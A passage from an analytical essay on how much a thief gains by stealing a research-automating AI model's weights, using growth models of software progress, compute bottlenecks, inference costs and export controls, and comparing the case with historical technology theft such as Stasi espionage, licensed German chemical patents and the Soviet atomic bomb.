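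Most estimates also measure how quickly the compute needed to train a model falls, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run each copy. Nobody knows whether research reduces both at the same rate. In the one comparison Tadepalli can make, the price of running open-weight models at a fixed level of performance fell about 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for better hardware. This is close to the rate for training, but it comes from a few models over less than two years.

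### What the owner's figures tell the thief

A thief whose supply of chips grows more slowly than the owner's did can treat the owner's r as a rough upper limit on its own. Improvements should be about equally hard for both to find, but the owner's historical r includes gains that came with growing compute, so the thief should expect a lower r.

The thief could also overestimate r by judging from its own past software progress. If it has long copied published methods, some of that progress came from other people's research. If half of the progress was copied, an apparent r of 1.2 would be nearer 0.6 for the thief's own work (own calculation). The thief would discover the error only when it had no more methods to copy.

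The owner's reported speed-up applies even less well to the thief, because it depends on how much of the research AI does. If copies of the model supply 80% of the thief's research effort and 30% of the owner's, making each copy 10% more productive adds about 8% to the thief's effort and 3% to the owner's (own calculation). In this respect, a thief with few good researchers is closer to the threshold than the owner, even though its total effort may be far smaller.

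The most useful figures for estimating r aren't public. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers for their recent rate of software progress, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. A thief that copied the owner's internal records along with the weights might find all three, and would then know more about r than any researcher cited here.

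Without those records, the thief would have to run its own test, and the first results would be misleading. In the earlier example of a permanent tenfold workforce, where r is 1, software improves 21-fold in the first year while research effort triples. Dividing software's growth rate by that of research effort gives an estimate for r of 2.8, which looks like runaway progress. Including the initial tenfold jump in the growth of research effort lowers the estimate to 0.9, close to the true value (own calculation).

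A better test would be to hold staff and chips fixed, let the copies do all the research and measure whether each doubling of the software level takes less time than the one before. If r is close to 1, any speed-up would take a long time to detect. With an r of 1.07, a λ of 0.6 and a first doubling that takes four months, five doublings take about 19 months, and the fifth is less than two weeks shorter than the first (own calculation). Ordinary variation in how long research projects take would easily hide this difference.

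## Can a shortage of compute limit the thief to a level effect?

Stealing a model's weights saves the thief only the compute for one final training run, which is a small part of what AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. Chinese developers appear to divide their compute in a similar way. A shortage of compute for experiments and other work could therefore hold back the thief's progress, however good the stolen model is.

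Most estimates of r don't capture this, because they treat research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model doesn't describe when a shortage of compute for experiments or training would prevent an explosion.

### Researchers without experiments

Someone has to test an idea for a better training method before anyone can rely on it. How much additional researchers achieve without additional experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Economists usually combine the two inputs like this:

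R = [w · E^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is research labour, human or AI, E is experiment compute, and w is the weight of experiments. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, the shortage puts a ceiling on research effort, however much labour is added. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes R = E^w · L^(1−w). Research effort then has no ceiling, but each additional researcher adds less than the one before.

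The table shows how much research effort rises when the thief adds AI labour but no extra experiments, with labour and experiments weighted equally (own calculations).

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers only doubles research effort. In the earlier example of a permanent tenfold workforce, the thief's software ended up ten times as good, a lead of 2.1 years. With this elasticity, it ends up only 1.8 times as good, a lead of about six and a half months (own calculation).

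The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to the second row. At that value, unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. Someone who believes that experiments and researchers are complements might therefore expect a negligible or an enormous speed-up, depending on σ.

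The ceiling also depends on what the thief is short of. If the thief has plenty of chips but few good researchers, experiments have a low weight. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 4 instead of 2 if that weight is a quarter, and only 1.3 if it is three quarters (own calculation).

Eth and Davidson object that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of the software level halves the compute needed for both an experiment and a copy, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity is, and the feedback threshold returns to r = 1 (own calculation). But this holds only if experiments stay the same in scope. If each new generation of models requires more ambitious experiments, an experiment may need as much compute as before.

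### What developers' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If developers responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

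Their first version compares pay and compute prices directly and gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, research labour could largely replace experiments, and a thief with a fixed stock of chips would need only an r above 1 for its progress to accelerate.

The second version assumes that useful experiments grow with the models they are meant to improve. It measures experiments by dividing a developer's research compute by the compute it uses to train its models. Compute has become cheaper, but training runs have grown so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than researchers' pay. This version gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. Better algorithms don't help either, because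 they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the final model in the same proportion.

Whether a thief can make up for missing experiments by running more copies depends on which version is right. Whitfill and Wu show that, with an elasticity below 1 and fixed compute, progress can accelerate only if β is below 0, in which case a constant team of human researchers would eventually have caused an explosion too. They find this fairly implausible.

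One statistical reason to prefer the second version is that adding training compute to the regression changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. However, the second version has worse data. The researchers had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. They applied it to every company and year, so the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by assumption. That ratio also conflicts with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments.

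The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu report that their results hold up qualitatively under several checks, but in one of them, which changes how they calculate the price of compute, the estimate from the first version drops below 1, to 0.89. With equal weights, that would imply a ceiling of roughly 300 (own calculation), which is so high that the thief might never notice it.

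In the second version, research compute matters relative to the size of the thief's own training runs. A thief with a tenth of the owner's chips could run as many near-frontier experiments as the owner does if it trained models with a tenth of the compute. But those models may be worse than the one it stole. To build a better successor, the thief needs experiments on the scale of that successor, and it has enough compute for only a few of those.

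Copies that are very good at predicting large-scale results from small tests could get around the compute shortage. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the final model is as informative as a full-size one, the thief can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant in their estimates, so they don't show what would happen if AI researchers were much better at it than people.

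Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, take the middle case, an elasticity of 1. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which leaves labour with a weight of one third. Progress at fixed compute then accelerates only if r × 1/3 is above 1. Their central estimate of r for language models, 1.89, gives a product of 0.63. Only the very top of the range for r, which ends at 3.21, would be enough.

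They conclude that analysing existing data again won't settle much, and propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to see how much the budget affects what they discover. They also want tests of how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. Only a few developers can run such tests at the largest scale. One commenter on the post doubted that this was the right approach, and would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its difficulty in learning from little data.

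Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could do this more cheaply by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The results would give a model's owner some idea of how much a thief with few chips could do with the model.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

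Suppose the copies find many improvements despite the shortage of experiments. The thief may still need a large training run to benefit from them, because some algorithms save a much greater share of compute in large runs than in small ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and their predecessor, LSTMs, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that switching to an early form of the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. By contrast, most of the later refinements they tested were about equally useful at every size they tried, and most cut compute by less than a factor of two.

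A revised version of the paper puts the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold, down from 6,930-fold in the earlier version. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Both bring larger gains as compute grows. In very small training runs, the gain over a decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's Law would have delivered through cheaper chips.

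The largest numbers here are extrapolations. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 are for training runs about a million times larger than the smallest runs used to fit the trends. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else developers have introduced since 2023. But the direction of the effect puts a thief with few chips at a disadvantage, because the same algorithm can be worth a factor of hundreds to the owner and much less to the thief, whether the thief's copies discover it or the thief steals it from the owner.

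Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show how far this could go:

C = min(A, T) · T

Capability (C) is training compute (T) multiplied by the level of the software (A), but raising A above T adds nothing. Suppose a thief has a T of 100 and an A of 25, in arbitrary units, which gives a capability of 2,500. If copies of the stolen model improve the software fourfold, capability reaches 10,000. If they improve it a thousandfold, capability is still 10,000 (own calculation). To exceed that, the thief needs more training compute. Tripling it would raise the ceiling ninefold, to 90,000.

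In this model, theft can bring the thief to its capability ceiling sooner but can't raise the ceiling. If the thief would have reached the ceiling anyway, its gain in capability disappears, even though its software may still be far better than it would have been without the theft. If its training compute keeps growing, its capability eventually grows only as fast as compute allows.

Nobody thinks the extreme model is literally true. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that developers found these algorithms only because they were planning large training runs. If so, a thief could have its copies of the model look for methods that suit small runs, as academic groups with little compute already do. The thief would have to depart from the owner's approach, though, because the owner chose its methods for a much bigger computer.

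The shortage also makes the best algorithms harder to find. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale need the most compute to discover and validate. Gundlach and colleagues say some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better, so a thief testing ideas on small models would reject them. This makes the owner's records more valuable, because a note that a method worked in a large training run can save the thief an experiment it lacks the compute to run.

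Gundlach and colleagues also show how growing compute can look like better research. If a developer keeps the same modern design and only trains it with more compute each year, its measured efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all compared with an ordinary transformer. A thief that judged its copies' research by the LSTM comparison would credit them with progress that came from added compute.

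### The cost of running the copies

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that stolen weights are worth less if the model's abilities depend on using a lot of inference compute. Ord imagines that training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, while developers use 100 times as much inference compute on each task. The thief then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which has been falling about fourfold a year. It must still pay to run the model, and running it as widely as the leading companies run theirs would cost much more than the training it avoided.

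This argument fits a thief that wants a cheaper product. But a thief that steals a research-automating model may be unable to train a similar one at any price, so the weights may be worth more to it than the training cost it avoids. Running costs matter here because they determine how many copies the thief can afford to run.

Developers can normally use the chips that trained a model to run a huge number of copies of it. Ord cites an estimate of "millions" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many. In the example of a tenfold workforce, the copies would then add only 9% to the thief's research effort, and the thief's lasting lead would shrink from 2.1 years to about a month (own calculation).

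Running the copies can also take chips away from experiments. Suppose the elasticity is 1, experiments have a weight of 70%, and the thief moves 30% of its experiment chips to running copies. The loss of experiments alone lowers research effort by 22%. To make up for this, the copies have to multiply the thief's research labour by 2.3 (own calculation).

However, research is a better use than most for copies that take a lot of compute to run. Ord notes that a user can adjust inference to the task, using 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on a hard mathematical problem and very little on an easy one. A thief could save its chips for the few decisions that matter most, such as which large experiment to run next. It also doesn't need to run all the copies in one place, since inference is much easier to spread across data centres than training.

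But more spending on copies may soon stop helping. METR tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements for around $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. A thief with a present-day model would run out of useful work for its copies before it ran out of chips. However, the agents' results come from a single run by a model that couldn't automate research, and a stolen model with that ability might do far better.

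Ord's argument reverses if the owner uses the compute-intensive inference during training. The owner can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to produce the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process. DeepMind trained the Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. Its network guided a search through thousands of possible continuations, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's results. A thief that stole such a network's weights would get the benefit of the search without having to repeat it.

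### When compute keeps growing

If the thief's compute keeps growing, a growth-rate effect is possible even when the feedback is too weak for an explosion.

Take the simple case in which AI does all the research, so that R = K·A, and let the thief's chips, K, increase at a constant rate. Research effort then grows as fast as chips and software together. Putting this into the long-run growth formula gives

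growth rate of A = r × (growth rate of K + growth rate of A)

and solving for the growth rate of A gives

growth rate of A = r/(1−r) × growth rate of K

This holds when r is below 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, r is 0.75 and software grows three times as fast as compute. If people did the research instead, and the thief's staff and experiments grew as fast as its chips, software would grow only 0.75 times as fast as compute. Automation therefore quadruples software's long-run growth rate, even though r is below 1 and the growth rate eventually levels off (own calculation).

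This is because each increase in chips now has repeated effects. More chips run more copies of the model, which improve the software, which lets the same chips run more or better copies. Each round adds less than the one before, so the total effect is finite.

Needing experiments greatly weakens the effect. Suppose the elasticity is 1, AI labour accounts for 30% of research effort and experiments for 70%, and compute for both grows at the same rate. Only the AI labour benefits from better software, so the formula becomes

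growth rate of A = r/(1 − 0.3r) × growth rate of compute

With an r of 0.75, the factor is 0.97, compared with 0.75 before automation. If the thief's compute triples every year, its software improves 2.9-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. This is still a growth-rate effect, because the thief gains another three and a half months on its no-theft path every year (own calculation).

The next table compares the outcomes for different elasticities (own calculations). It assumes an r of 0.75, compute that triples every year, and a staff that would have grown equally fast without the theft.

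| Elasticity between AI labour and experiments | Software growth relative to compute growth | Annual improvement in software |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.75 | 2.3× |
| Below 1 | 0.75 | 2.3× |
| Exactly 1, with 30% AI labour | 0.97 | 2.9× |
| Above 1 | 3 | 27× |

When the elasticity is below 1, AI labour soon becomes so plentiful that only experiment compute limits research effort. Research effort then grows as fast as experiment compute, as it did before, so the thief gets a level effect.

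A thief that was short of people before the theft is an exception. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, the slower-growing input determines the long-run growth rate. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, while its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold. If a thief's inputs were growing at those rates, a shortage of people would eventually limit its research. Replacing them with copies of the model would let its research grow as fast as its experiments and raise the long-run growth rate of its software by about half (own calculation).

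A growth-rate effect of this kind also requires two other things. First, the thief must build its discoveries into its AI researchers. With a frozen model, AI labour grows only as fast as the chips that run it, and the factor stays at 0.75. Second, the thief must have no other way to automate its research. Otherwise its lead would start to shrink when it would have automated the work by itself. In the 30% example, once the lead was small, it would halve about every year (own calculation).

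If compute stops growing, long-run growth falls to zero in every row where r is below 1. The slowdown comes quickly when research depends on experiments. With the same 30% share, each doubling of the software level takes 1.54 times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the fourth takes more than 14 months and the fifth about 22 (own calculation).

### Can the thief get more chips?

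How fast the thief's compute grows therefore matters more in the long run than how much it has on the day of the theft. If the thief could buy a constant share of the world's AI chips, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year at the recent pace of chip production.

Some states can't freely buy advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. A thief subject to such controls can try to make its own chips, rent computers in other countries or smuggle what it needs. The theft can have a growth-rate effect even if these sources supply less compute than the owner has, but only if the thief's stock of compute keeps growing at a good pace.

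Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply an r of about 0.96, with compute making up two thirds of research effort. If a developer with OpenAI's growth in compute automated the remaining third, its software would improve sixfold a year instead of threefold. Suppose a thief has the same model and the same r, but export controls hold its compute growth to 50% a year, and its staff would have grown as fast as OpenAI's without automation. Automation would then raise its software growth only from about 1.7-fold to 1.8-fold a year (own calculation), which is almost no growth-rate effect.

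For this reason, controls can slow the thief's progress in software as well as hardware. Gundlach and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the dependence of algorithms on scale, and expect energy limits, limited chip supply or regulation to slow algorithmic progress substantially. As Whitfill and Wu note, Amodei has argued for chip controls partly because a country briefly ahead in AI could use its AI to stay ahead. Controls wouldn't take back what the thief gained on the day of the theft, or stop it from running the stolen model on chips it already has.

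Nobody can triple their compute every year forever. Developers need power and building sites as well as chips, and in the United States local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If compute kept growing at that rate, the cost of new chips would eventually reach a large share of the economy. When growth in compute slows, growth in software slows in proportion, so even a growth-rate effect multiplies a rate that is likely to fall.

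A company with a better model could buy more chips, because it earns more or persuades investors that it will. Suppose every 1% increase in the product of the thief's software level and its number of chips brings in enough money for 0.2% more chips. In the 30% example, the thief's compute would then grow 1.65 times as fast as it otherwise would. If each 1% increase paid for about 0.5% more chips, the thief's progress would accelerate rather than settle at a constant growth rate (own calculation).

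This revenue loop works better for the owner than for the thief. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that investors still fund most of their spending. A thief has to hide where its model came from, which makes it harder to sell access or attract investors. A state could pay from its budget instead, but if export controls keep it from buying chips, more money does little until someone can supply them.

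The hardware loop could solve that problem. The copies might help design better chips, improve factory yields or develop the machines that the thief can't import. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how automated research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and how higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so software research doesn't have to pass the threshold by itself. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

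The date comes from a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI, and it depends on progress in chips and the rest of the economy as well as in software. A thief that controls only part of the chip supply chain can't assume it will make the same progress. It may have good chip designers but be unable to buy the machines that make the most advanced chips, and a model trained to improve AI software may know little about building those machines. Even with a correct design, building a working factory takes time. For such a thief, 5% automation of hardware research might produce better chip designs for years before it increased the number of copies of the model the thief could run.

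## Has copied technology raised the copier's own rate of innovation?

In the growth models, stolen know-how gives a thief only a fading gain, because it saves the thief work without adding researchers. States and companies have copied one another's technology for centuries, so this prediction can be checked against historical cases. A new industry or a working weapon is evidence that the copier gained something, but not that it innovated faster afterwards. Testing that requires comparing what the copier later invented with what it would have invented without copying, and few cases allow the comparison.

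### East German spying

The best data come from East Germany, whose security ministry, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in Western companies. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without this spying, the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. By that estimate, spying raised the ratio by about 15% (own calculation). Total factor productivity is the output an industry gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

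Glitz and Meyersson (2017), an earlier version of the study, describes a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants, with keywords for each piece. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match the information to 16 industries. They compared how much information an industry received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. The gap tended to narrow after an industry received an unusually large amount of information.

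This pattern alone doesn't prove that the reports helped. A burst of invention in West Germany would widen the gap and also give the spies more to steal, and the Stasi may have targeted industries that it expected to catch up or fall behind. So the researchers looked for changes in the flow of reports that the Stasi had not chosen to make. In one test they predicted the flow from informants who were already in place in 1970. In another they used the reports lost when productive informants stopped supplying information, for example because they retired or changed jobs. Both tests gave larger effects than the simple comparison, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The reports also had no clear effect on West Germany's gap with 18 other developed countries, which never received them.

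In the 2017 estimates, an industry that got ahead of its usual productivity path lost about half of the extra productivity within three years. At that rate, the gain from a single batch of reports would shrink to a quarter of its original size after six years. With a steady flow of reports at the average level, productivity would settle about 9% above its path without spying, which is a level effect (own calculations).

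The gains may have faded more slowly than estimated, because errors in measuring productivity also look like gains that disappear. The study is also poorly suited to finding a growth-rate effect for the whole economy. It compares industries and periods with one another, so its controls remove anything that sped up all industries equally.

Most of the reports seem to have been useless. The gains came mainly from the few that the Stasi graded "very valuable", about 3% of those it graded. The gains were also largest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, and Glitz and Meyersson found no clear gain where it was furthest behind. They argue that engineers must already know a good deal to use what they receive. A thief far behind the owner may likewise learn less from the owner's research notes than one close behind.

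About two thirds of the reports that the researchers could match to an industry concerned computers and electronics, yet East Germany still lost ground in that industry. West German productivity there was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The 2017 version estimates that it would have reached 6.6 times without spying. An observer who saw only the widening gap would have wrongly concluded that spying had failed.

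### Displaced research

East German industries that received more Stasi reports later applied for fewer patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information was associated with a fall in patenting of about half the average rate (own calculation). West German patenting didn't change. The Stasi estimated that its spying had saved the economy about 75 million marks in research spending.

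The importance of the lost research is harder to judge. In the 2017 simulation, East Germany does more research of its own if it can't spy, and this makes up for about a quarter of the productivity it would otherwise lose (own calculation). But this estimate depends on patents raising productivity. In *Innovation Under Central Planning*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, Frieling (2021) found no significant relationship between patents and productivity across the same number of East German sectors from 1950 to 1989. The displaced research may not have been worth much, or patents may be a poor measure of it.

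The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, considers the programme a failure. She argues that secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs, and that East German innovation suffered as the state put more and more resources into stealing technology. Glitz and Meyersson call the programme a success because they find it raised productivity. Both could be right, since a country can become more productive by using foreign inventions while becoming less inventive itself.

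Under the research equation, a thief that does less research of its own because of the theft can end up permanently worse off. In the earlier example, stolen know-how multiplied the thief's software level by nine, but after four years the level was only 1.1 times what it would have been without the theft. If the thief also permanently cut its research effort by a fifth, its software after four years would be 10% worse than without the theft, and eventually 20% worse (own calculation).

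### German patents in American hands

US chemical companies did more research of their own after they gained access to foreign inventions. During the First World War, the US government confiscated the patents of German and other enemy owners under the Trading with the Enemy Act. From 1919, it licensed the patents to American firms for less than the market rate.

*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry where firms had licensed at least one of these patents with about 6,900 fields where they had not. After the war, patenting by US inventors rose about 20% more in the licensed fields. French inventors, who couldn't use the licences, showed no such rise, which makes it less likely that the licensed fields had simply become more promising for everyone. Baten, Bianchi and Moser did find that German invention rose by 28% where the Americans had taken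 licences, so that explanation remains possible. But they also report that fields with licensing started at a disadvantage, which would make the true effect larger.

The size of the American effect depends on which patent fields are counted. Patent offices file an invention under one main field and often several secondary ones. When Moser and Voena counted only the main fields, patenting rose by just 8% in fields with at least one licence, which was not statistically significant. The number of licences in a field still had a significant effect. Since the study compares fields, some of the increase could also come from firms moving chemists from other fields into licensed ones, which would raise total invention by less.

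The licences brought little immediate gain. By late 1919, US companies had produced only about a hundred more dyes than before the war. The rise in patents became statistically significant in 1927 and reached its full size in 1931. Allowing for patent office delays, the strongest effect on invention came six to nine years after most of the licences. It was still large in the late 1930s, shortly before the data end.

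Patent counts can't show whether a lasting increase in patents reflects a level effect or a growth-rate effect, because that depends on what each patent represents. Suppose a field has a technology level of 100 and improves by 10% a year, so it adds 10 units in the next year. If its level were 20% higher and it still improved by 10% a year, it would add 12. So if each patent represents a fixed amount of new technology, a lasting 20% level effect would produce 20% more patents every year (own calculation). If each patent instead represents a fixed percentage improvement, the licences raised the growth rate for as long as the extra patenting lasted. The late 1930s are also harder to interpret than the early 1930s, because chemists who had lost their posts in Nazi Germany were by then arriving in the United States.

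### Learning what the patents left out

The delay shows that chemists needed a lot of knowledge that the patents did not contain. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. An American chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug from the German patent. BASF patented the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, with detailed temperatures and pressures but without the particulars of the catalysts. US firms took nearly a decade to replicate it.

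Economists call this kind of knowledge tacit, because people learn it from experience and don't or can't write it down. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired all of Bayer's American production equipment as well as its patents, but couldn't work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody who was left knew how to run the machines. A thief who has a model's weights but not the experience of training it could get stuck in a similar way when trying to build a successor.

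American firms eventually learned to invent by producing the chemicals themselves. Du Pont's later patenting in a field rose about four times as much when it held a licence itself as when another firm did. This doesn't prove that using a technology teaches a company to invent, since Du Pont may have taken licences where it already planned to do research. But the long delay also fits the idea that firms learned through production.

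Access to foreign technology increased research in the United States and reduced it in East Germany. American chemists could already read the German patents, which were public. They gained the right to make and sell the products, which gave them a reason to invest in laboratories. East German state enterprises often sent the Stasi lists of the technology they wanted, so stolen technology could replace a research project. This can only partly explain the opposite results, because the two economies also differed in many other ways.

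### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a theft that saved time. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the US weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that without the intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which means the theft saved roughly two years.

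This estimate is a historian's judgement of how the Soviet programme would have gone without the intelligence it had, and there is no control group to check it against. One piece of evidence is that Soviet scientists were also working on their own design, tested in 1951, which was lighter and considerably more powerful than the copy. Without what they learned from copying, they might have finished it later, but they didn't need another American blueprint to improve on the first.

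Stealing the design gave the Soviet Union a bomb about two years early. It is much less clear whether the theft also sped up later Soviet weapons research. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon of its own design in 1953, but the programme also had excellent physicists and an enormous share of the country's resources, which could explain the rapid progress even if the theft had no lasting effect. Unlike the East German enterprises, the bomb programme continued its own research while copying. The blueprint also couldn't provide uranium or the plants to turn it into plutonium, just as stolen weights don't come with chips.

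### The Soviet computer

The Soviet Union also copied the IBM System/360, a family of computers of different sizes, announced in 1964, that could all run the same programs. Soviet engineers had built capable machines, including the BESM-6 from Sergei Lebedev's institute, but the country's computers were mostly incompatible with one another and had little software. In the late 1960s the government decided to build a family of System/360-compatible computers with its East European allies, largely so that they could use IBM's software. Lebedev opposed the plan.

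The immediate gain was a common standard and a large stock of programs that Soviet programmers didn't have to write. But the first copies only appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the successor, the System/370, and the next Soviet series was based on that. The copying programme took over much of the industry's design work, but the BESM-6 stayed in production for many years, and Lebedev's institute went on to develop another line of its own, the Elbrus. Whether Soviet computing would have done better without the copies is a matter of opinion, because no similar country refused to copy, and Soviet factories would have struggled to make good components for any design.

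East Germany had a similar experience on a smaller scale. By 1970 its engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including the System/360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. The industry later needed advanced memory chips, and in 1986 the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit chip. Informants delivered several items in 1988. According to Macrakis, quoted in an article carried by the technology news site OODA Loop, East German espionage reached its limit with these chips, because they required far more than the earlier copies had. In the same article, Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up" and not a way to become a world leader.

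The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) goes further and describes Soviet acquisitions as often leading to technical dead ends, though the atomic bomb was not one. The difference may lie partly in how quickly the original technology was improved. A working bomb remains useful after the other side builds a better one, whereas a copied computer loses much of its value once its successor is on sale, and the copier has to start again. AI models are more like computers in this respect.

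### When the stolen thing can do research

None of the technology in these cases could do research. A chip design, a dye patent or a computer added to what the copier knew or could make, but people still had to invent whatever came next. The East German results are therefore useful evidence about stolen training methods, but much weaker evidence about stolen research labour.

A stolen model might also shorten the learning period that held the copiers back. In the late 1980s, the Stasi took about four months on average to grade the reports it didn't grade on the day they arrived. Copies of a capable model could read such reports within hours and start testing the ideas in them. Much of the experience that goes into training AI models also comes from writing and running code, which the copies could do themselves. But Du Pont's chemists had to learn from many failed batches. The equivalent for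 a thief is failed training runs, some of them large, and reading reports faster wouldn't make those runs cheaper.

Displacement would also work differently. When an East German company stopped researching a product because the Stasi had obtained it, the country did less research. A thief that hands its staff's work to copies of a model may do more research in total. It would be worse off later if the copies stopped finding improvements and it no longer had people who could train a better model. The bomb programme is a better example for such a thief to follow than East German electronics, because it kept its own designers working while it copied.

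Recruiting foreign scientists is a closer precedent than copying patents for stealing a model that does research. Moser and Voena note that Germany dismissed 1,100 scientists from its universities after the Nazis' civil service law of 1933, and that many of them moved to the United States. An émigré chemist brings tacit knowledge that a patent doesn't contain, and can teach it to colleagues. A stolen model may have less of that knowledge, particularly about its own training, but the country that stole it could run thousands of copies at once, which is impossible with a chemist.

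## Does the thief gain on the owner?

Spying made East Germany's computer industry more productive, but the industry still fell further behind West Germany's. A thief who steals a research-automating model could also keep falling behind, because the owner has the model too. If the model speeds up research equally on both sides, the thief's pace relative to the owner's is the same as before either had it. The theft then spares the thief a period of falling behind even faster, but doesn't put the thief on course to overtake the owner. Banerjee, by contrast, expects a stolen model to help a lagging country leapfrog its rivals.

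### The same model with a fifth of the chips

Suppose the thief steals the owner's know-how along with the weights, so both start at the same software level. AI does all the research on both sides. Compute is fixed, and the thief has a fifth as much as the owner. As in the earlier feedback calculations, research effort is K·A and λ is 0.6.

When both are at the same software level, the thief progresses at (1/5)^0.6, or 38%, of the owner's pace. This is more than a fifth because the owner's extra copies partly duplicate one another's work. The thief's pace would be 20% of the owner's if λ were 1, and 62% if λ were 0.3.

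Whatever r is, the thief needs 2.6 times as long as the owner to reach any given software level. A year after the theft, the thief has reached the level the owner had after about four and a half months, and it falls another 7.4 months behind every year (own calculation). The effect of this delay on the quality of the thief's software depends on r. The table shows the owner's software level as a multiple of the thief's, assuming the owner's first doubling takes four months (own calculations).

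| Years after the theft | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 13 | 32 |
| 4 | 13 | 170 | 300,000 |

If r is 0.75, the owner's software eventually becomes 125 times as good as the thief's, whatever their starting levels. With a β of 0.8, A^0.2 rises by the same amount every month, and the thief's monthly increase is 0.38 times the owner's. As these increases accumulate, the starting levels become negligible, so the thief's A^0.2 tends towards 0.38 times the owner's. Its A therefore tends towards 0.38^5, or 1/125, of the owner's.

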